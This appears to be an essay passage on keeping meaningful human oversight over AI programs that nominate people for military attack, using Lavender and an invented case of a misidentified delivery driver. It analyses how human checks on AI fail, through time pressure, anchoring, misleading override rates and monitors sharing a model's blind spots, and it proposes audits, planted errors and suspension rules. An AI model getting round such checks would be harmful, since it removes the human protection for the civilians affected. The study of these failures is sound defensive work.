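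A rule against using certain categories of data for targeting would protect the driver without requiring him to do anything. In its March briefing, Privacy International mentioned biometric systems that people must use to receive humanitarian aid. If states barred armies from using aid records for targeting, a family could register for food without giving armies data they could use against it. The rule would also make some fighters harder to target, because they collect aid too. It would be hard to enforce once an army had copied the records, which is a reason to place duties on whoever holds them first.

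### Whether the law needs a person who judges

These proposals reflect a disagreement about why a human should decide at all. One argument is based on whom the law addresses. The experts provisionally agreed in December that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Human Rights Watch argues that the law therefore presupposes a decision-maker with the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgment. A program can calculate that a strike will probably kill three civilians, but someone has to decide whether that is excessive for the expected military advantage.

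Russia and others reply that new rules are unnecessary if the law already requires this. They are right about the outcome, since existing law already forbids soldiers to attack the driver, who is a civilian. But it leaves the procedure largely to the attacker, so Israel's military and its critics can both appeal to the duty to verify while disagreeing about whether officers really checked. Pakistan argued in March that a safeguard should be judged by whether it meets present challenges, not by whether the words already appear in the law.

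If legal duties fall on people, then people must make sure that an attack is lawful, but it doesn't follow that someone must approve every shot. A commander who sends a weapon against warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea may have made every necessary judgement before launch, but a commander who sends one to find fighters in a town cannot know in advance who will be standing next to them.

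### Answering for the decision

Another argument for requiring a human decision is that someone must answer for it. If a machine selects the driver and he dies, his family cannot put the machine on trial. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) accepts that someone must be responsible but denies that this person has to supervise the weapon while it operates. He argues that people can exercise meaningful control beforehand by setting the weapon's parameters, limiting where they use it and tying each use to a distinct human decision. He thinks some definitions of meaningful human control would in effect ban such weapons.

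Wood compares such a weapon to a thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the office. A visiting colleague has a medical condition and may fall ill in the cold. Wood considers the thermostat to be under the owner's control, even if the owner can adjust it only in the morning, and the owner is at fault for not thinking of the colleague. An officer who sends out a weapon without considering who else is in the area would be responsible in the same way.

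The thermostat comparison is persuasive when users know what they have asked for, as someone who sets a temperature does. An officer who sets a threshold of 80 on a program like Lavender chooses only the number, and the program calculates from old data which habits add up to 80. Wood distinguishes "will-extending" systems from "will-offloading" ones. A program that identifies an army's enemies seems closer to will-offloading, even though an officer approves each name.

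Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith, arguing that no rule would matter to those that don't. Many armies fall between good faith and bad. The officers who described Lavender said they were under pressure to produce more targets, not that anyone wanted to kill the wrong men. Under that pressure, commanders can easily loosen limits they set in advance, as Israeli commanders did with limits on civilian deaths. A second decision closer to the attack gives someone another chance to object.

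Such a decision doesn't guarantee accountability, however. If an officer has 20 seconds to decide and no access to the evidence, his signature lets others blame him for an error he could not have found. The commander who set the pace and the staff who chose the data may deserve more of the blame. Wood's emphasis on earlier decisions is useful because it directs investigators to their choices.

### Being killed as a data point

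The last argument would hold even if the software never made a mistake. Guyot and Moyes object to processing people en masse as objects and labelling them for violence. WGCU describes how someone could program a swarm of drones to kill everyone who wears a red sweater or speaks a certain language. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, says letting fully autonomous weapons kill would cross "a moral red line".

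Armies have long killed people without considering them as individuals. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it, and the law may permit the attack. Anyone making this argument therefore has to explain why software is worse. Their best answer is that a system that selects people by their traits classifies each of them, for example as a fighter, without anyone considering whether the classification is correct. That objection applies equally to an officer who approves a score without looking at the file, so it supports requiring a human to examine the evidence, not just to be present.

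Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a machine may make fewer mistakes. Russia told the preparatory meeting that these weapons could significantly reduce harm. If officers wrongly selected ten people in every 1,000 and a machine wrongly selected five, requiring officers to decide would kill five more innocent people per 1,000 attacks. Knowing that a person had made the decision would be little comfort to their families. No published comparison shows that machines already make fewer mistakes than officers when selecting people, but they might eventually do so.

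Even then, the figures would only support letting the machine make the selection. An officer who can veto its choices but not add to them cannot increase the number of people wrongly selected. If he catches two of the five mistakes, three remain. But his review takes time, and he can spare fighters by mistake. These drawbacks may be too serious against an incoming missile, but they are much smaller when the target is a man asleep at home whom an army has been watching for a month.

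## What a working human check needs: people, time, information, authority and records

An officer with a veto can spare a man wrongly targeted in his home only by discovering the mistake. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), which looks at oversight outside the armed forces, uses four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and others. Overseers must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of themselves (not exhausted, for instance) and want to do the job properly. The check fails if any of these conditions is missing.

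The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* calls for something similar from armies, including the practical ability to disregard an output. The paper comments on a report that the ICRC commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel.

### Who needs to look

An intelligence analyst can tell whether the records fit together. If the delivery driver's phone spends weekdays near a bakery and weekends at a building site across town, an analyst who compares the times may suspect that two men use it. But the analyst may not understand what either man says. That takes a linguist who knows local slang, such as the "watermelon" that confused Israeli software. Someone who knows the town might explain that its bakeries send vans out before dawn, so stops at five in the morning are normal.

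A data specialist checks how often the program is wrong about people like the driver. By reviewing 300 files instead of one, the specialist can see whether the program has begun to flag delivery workers in general. A legal adviser considers whether the driver would be a lawful target even if every record were accurate, since delivering bread to a house where fighters live would not make him one.

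British doctrine adds a policy adviser. According to the article in War on the Rocks, the legal adviser advises on whether the force could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser on whether it should. The article gives the hypothetical example of a commander who is a lawful target but is also exploring a ceasefire through a secret channel. An analyst could not learn from his phone records that killing him would end the talks.

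These people don't all need to see every file. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. Some people correct single outputs as they appear, others watch results over weeks and have the system retrained or redesigned, and compliance staff enforce the rules. When the researchers applied this framework to hiring software, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. An army would therefore need to name one officer responsible for each decision, however many specialists advise on it.

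In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) calls for training throughout a system's life, because commanders who keep following its recommendations may lose the ability to judge for themselves. Analysts could regularly work through some files without the system. This would also help a unit keep working if someone had to switch the system off.

### What they need to see

The ICRC warns that complex software can merge many analyses that each used to involve a person into a single output, leaving the user to decide only whether to trust the system. Blanchard and Bruun suggest checking outputs at several stages of targeting and making someone responsible for how much weight each output carries in the wider intelligence assessment. In the driver's case, someone would confirm who carries the phone before the program scored the phone's movements.

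*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) says staff should also see which model and version produced an output, where its data came from and which rules shaped it. A useful screen might contain the following, with invented details:

| Information | In the driver's file | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source and age of each record | The phone company registered the phone to him 14 months ago; nobody has checked since | Find out who carries it now |
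| Reasons for the score | Short stops, and calls to two suspects | Look for an innocent explanation |
| Known error rate | In the last audit, 30% of people with scores from 80 to 85 were harmless | Treat his 83 as weak evidence |
| Evidence the program did not use | The bakery's delivery schedule | Compare it with his stops |

The error rate has to be for scores close to his, not an average over the whole list like the figure for Lavender.

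The last row matters most. The ICRC doubts that an attacker who relies on a single system's output can meet the legal duty to assess the available information. A second program that reads the same phone records would hardly help, for the same reasons that SKYNET's reviewers were a weak check.

The order in which reviewers see information also affects their judgement. Dorsey describes anchoring, in which an early figure, such as a casualty estimate, pulls later judgements towards it even when new information points elsewhere. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. The screen could therefore hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion, although people in the experiments often abandoned a correct first answer anyway.

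### How many cases a team can check

A simple formula gives a team's capacity:

cases per day = reviewers × hours per day ÷ hours per case

Twelve reviewers who each work eight hours a day and spend 45 minutes on each case can review 128 cases a day (12 × 8 ÷ 0.75). If the program nominates 400 people a day and the team reviews them all, each case gets an average of 14.4 minutes.

The commander can then find more staff, accept fewer nominations or settle for a weaker check. Giving all 400 people the full 45 minutes would take 38 reviewers. If the team reviews only 128 a day and the program keeps nominating 400, the queue grows by 272 files a day. After a week 1,904 files would be waiting, and the oldest would describe where someone was living a week ago. If the team instead divides its time among all 400, each file gets 14.4 minutes. A reviewer can probably read a file in that time, but will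 rarely be able to get a call translated or trace an employer.

The team could combine short and full reviews. A five-minute look at all 400 cases would take about 33 of the team's 96 hours and leave time for 83 full reviews. The short look should only allow a reviewer to discard or postpone a case. If it also allowed approval, the team would again be approving cases on a weak check.

The formula overestimates capacity, because nobody concentrates for eight hours without a break. With six useful hours, the team can handle 96 cases, or 48 if two people must review each case separately. The formula also applies to each kind of specialist. If every case needs ten minutes of a lawyer's time, 128 cases take more than 21 hours, so two lawyers working eight hours each would get through only 96.

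The 45 minutes should be based on tests of how long reviewers need to catch most errors, not on how much time is available. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses.

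That approach suits exams, where a student can usually appeal, and perhaps a list of people whom soldiers will only ask for identification. It doesn't suit a list of people to kill, because some names on it would go unexamined. Ghanem proposes five criteria for how much a machine may do alone in software security: the consequences of an error, whether anyone can reverse it, how urgent the decision is, how easily someone can verify it, and how exposed it is to an adversary. These criteria transfer fairly well to armies. An attack on a house needs the fullest review because an error would have severe consequences and nobody could reverse it.

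Dorsey says that when software produces very long lists of targets, staff under time pressure sometimes skip verification entirely. The ICRC, citing a 2016 US Army handbook, notes that slowing down, which it calls "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. An army could apply this by capping target nominations at the number its reviewers can check, so that a commander who wanted more targets would first have to find more reviewers.

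### Authority to refuse and to stop

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty* says authorised staff should be able to reject an output without disrupting the rest of the work. If approving a name takes one click but rejecting it takes a two-page form and a call to a colonel, tired staff will approve it. Gaube and colleagues also warn against productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. To follow this advice, an army would stop counting approvals as output and would not penalise an officer for refusing in good faith. A superior who disagreed could send the case to a second reviewer and record the reason.

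The same paper calls for automatically escalating ambiguous cases to a higher level and never letting an output trigger force directly. A sensible extension would be to take no action until the review is complete. For example, if the linguist is ill and nobody else can translate the driver's calls, the nomination would lapse at the end of the shift.

For someone already in detention, a default of "no action" could mean leaving them there, so the default should instead be release by a fixed hour unless an officer records specific grounds to hold them. Defence against incoming missiles also needs an exemption from the "no action" default.

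Someone also has to check that operators are technically able to refuse. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's rules for buying software to an imaginary targeting program. The program's manager must follow the Pentagon's policy on responsible AI, but the rules contain no fixed mechanism for verifying, before the program enters its execution phase, that human oversight is technically possible. A short test would help, in which one operator rejects a nomination, another halts the program, and an official confirms that both commands worked.

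Gaube and colleagues give an example of suspending a whole system, from a hospital where software looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist who finds a false result corrects that patient's report. If the errors form a pattern, a committee can limit the software to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the supplier. An army could similarly stop using a program in one district, or for one kind of evidence, and keep using it elsewhere.

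Their framework calls for thresholds set in advance but offers none for armies. For a program that nominates people, the grounds for suspension might be:

- an audit finds more errors among approved names than the limit set before the program's first use;
- reviewers miss more than a fixed share of the errors that testers plant;
- people's habits change suddenly, for example after an evacuation order, and nobody has tested the program since;
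- the supplier or the army changes the software or its data sources without a new test;
- the logs fail, so that nobody can tell whether the program is still within its limits.

The ICRC's observation that enemy deception can quickly make training data obsolete is another reason for the third rule.

The audit has to be large enough to support a decision. Suppose the limit on the error rate is 5%. If auditors find two errors in a sample of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. If they find 20 in a sample of 200, the range narrows to about 6% to 15%, all of it above the limit, and the program should stop. The officer who decides whether to stop it should work for the army but should not be responsible for producing targets.

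### Records, and why the override rate says little

A log should record the input data, the output and software version, what the reviewer saw and decided, and what happened afterwards. Blanchard and Bruun note that states already broadly accept audit trails as a measure for autonomous weapons, and suggest extending such measures to decision support. The War on the Rocks article illustrates the value of audit trails with the mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021. Investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, and an army can learn from that. Investigators cannot get past a program's nomination if nobody can trace how the program reached it.

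An army that wants to show its officers think for themselves may point to how often they override the program. Suppose two teams each review 400 nominations, 40 of them wrong:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations rejected | 40 | 40 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong nominations caught | 36 | 8 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 4 | 32 |
| Correct nominations rejected | 4 | 32 |

The override rate is identical, but Team B approves eight times as many wrong names. Planted errors would reveal the difference.

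*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) shows how to measure this among people supervising AI agents that write software. Participants worked through six programming tasks, some with an obvious defect, some with a hidden one and some with none. The study measured separately how carefully participants thought they had checked, what they visibly did to check, and whether they dealt with any defect. A military log of clicks and minutes would capture only the visible behaviour, and an officer who spends 45 minutes on a file and feels thorough can still approve the wrong man.

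Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. A tester might plant a schoolteacher with an ordinary life, whereas the program's own mistakes tend to be people who look like fighters. Ghanem offers a way to measure the difference:

ratio = share of the program's own errors that reviewers miss ÷ share of independently planted errors that they miss

A ratio of 1 means that the reviewers fail independently of the program. Suppose they miss 20% of planted errors, but auditors who reinvestigate a sample find that they miss 50% of the program's own errors, a ratio of 2.5. If 10% of 400 nominations are wrong, someone relying on the planted errors alone would expect 8 wrong names to get through, but 20 would.

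### One nomination, from alert to correction

In an invented case, the program gives the delivery driver a score of 83, three points above the threshold, and at 6:10 in the morning nominates him for attack. The nomination goes into a queue marked "no action".

An analyst opens the file at nine, with the score hidden, and sees about 40 short stops a week and several calls to two suspects. The phone's registration is 14 months old. The analyst records a first opinion, "insufficient evidence", and then sees the score and the reasons for it, with the stops contributing most.

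A linguist spends 20 minutes on the intercepted calls. One suspect asks for "thirty, and not the burnt ones", which the program had marked as possible code. The linguist thinks he means loaves, but this is only a guess until the analyst finds the bakery's public delivery times, which match the weekday stops. The weekend journeys don't match, and the voice on those calls is different, because the driver's brother has been borrowing the phone.

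The data specialist reports that the program was trained without information about people's jobs, and that the last audit found several other delivery workers among the program's mistakes. The legal adviser concludes that nothing in the file shows the driver taking part in hostilities. At 9:45 the officer responsible rejects the nomination and writes two sentences explaining why.

If the work stopped here, the program would process the same stops the next morning and nominate him again. So the analyst separates the brother's journeys from the driver's file and adds the driver's job, with the source and date. The program then calculates a new score of 31. The original version stays in a sealed log that investigators can search but the program cannot use. The officer also blocks any new nomination that relies only on the old evidence.

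The log shows that by then the program had already sent the driver's name to a checkpoint, a drone unit and an allied army. Each receives a notice to correct or delete the entry, which contained an identity error, and to confirm by the evening. The checkpoint and the drone unit reply, but the ally does not, so the officer keeps the notice open and calls the ally the next day. The program had also raised the scores of two of the driver's customers because they often spoke to him, so the data specialist has it recalculate both scores.

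The specialist searches for the same pattern and finds 23 more people whom the program flagged mainly for short stops. The officer in charge of the system suspends nominations based on short stops until someone has tested a correction, so the postman and the district nurse no longer depend on a reviewer noticing the error.

The rejection does not prove that the driver is innocent, since a man who delivers bread could also carry messages. The army may investigate further if it has lawful grounds, but it needs new evidence to nominate him again.

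### Cost, delay, secrecy and false reassurance

For 400 nominations a day, the full process would need 26 reviewers on top of the original 12, and nine lawyers if each case took ten minutes of legal advice. An army can reduce this cost by nominating fewer people. The shortage of specialists is harder to fix, because an army cannot train someone to speak a local dialect fluently in a month, whatever its budget. An army without such a speaker should treat intercepted speech in that dialect as unverified, even if that means losing some genuine targets.

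Delay can also lead to deaths, because a fighter who escapes during a review may kill someone the next day. The War on the Rocks article accepts that existing reviews cannot keep up with AI and proposes using AI for oversight too. A program could act as a "red team" that continuously looks for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation. This could help with old dates and shared phones, since software can check thousands of files for them overnight. But the article concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. By Ghanem's argument, a red team built on the same model or data as the system it checks will also tend to miss that system's errors.

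Ghanem thinks different methods, including simple fixed rules, can restore some of that independence. A rule that returned every file with a phone registration more than a year old would have stopped the driver's nomination within a second.

Secrecy is a serious concern because the logs would show a spy whom the army was watching, how, and where it had been wrong. The army can store informers' names separately and limit who may open a complete file. Correction notices are harder to handle. If a notice omits the source of the error, an ally with its own file on the driver cannot tell whether its evidence came from the same place. The army can include a short category, such as "identity error" or "source withdrawn", so that the ally knows what to recheck without learning anyone's name.

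The most troubling objection to these procedures is that they could make a bad system look respectable. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a person at the end of the process may have no real influence on the decision and still take the blame. She borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that research on whether oversight works has had mixed results, though it cites cases in which operators caught a machine's errors.

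More paperwork will not answer this objection. Bode suggests that armies map how much people and machines shape each stage of their work, and decide where a large machine role is acceptable. She thinks such a role may be less of a problem in data processing than in target nomination. The test with planted errors can show whether the people at each stage make any difference. If a team still misses most of those errors after more training and time, its approval adds almost nothing, and the army should judge the program as if no human were checking it.
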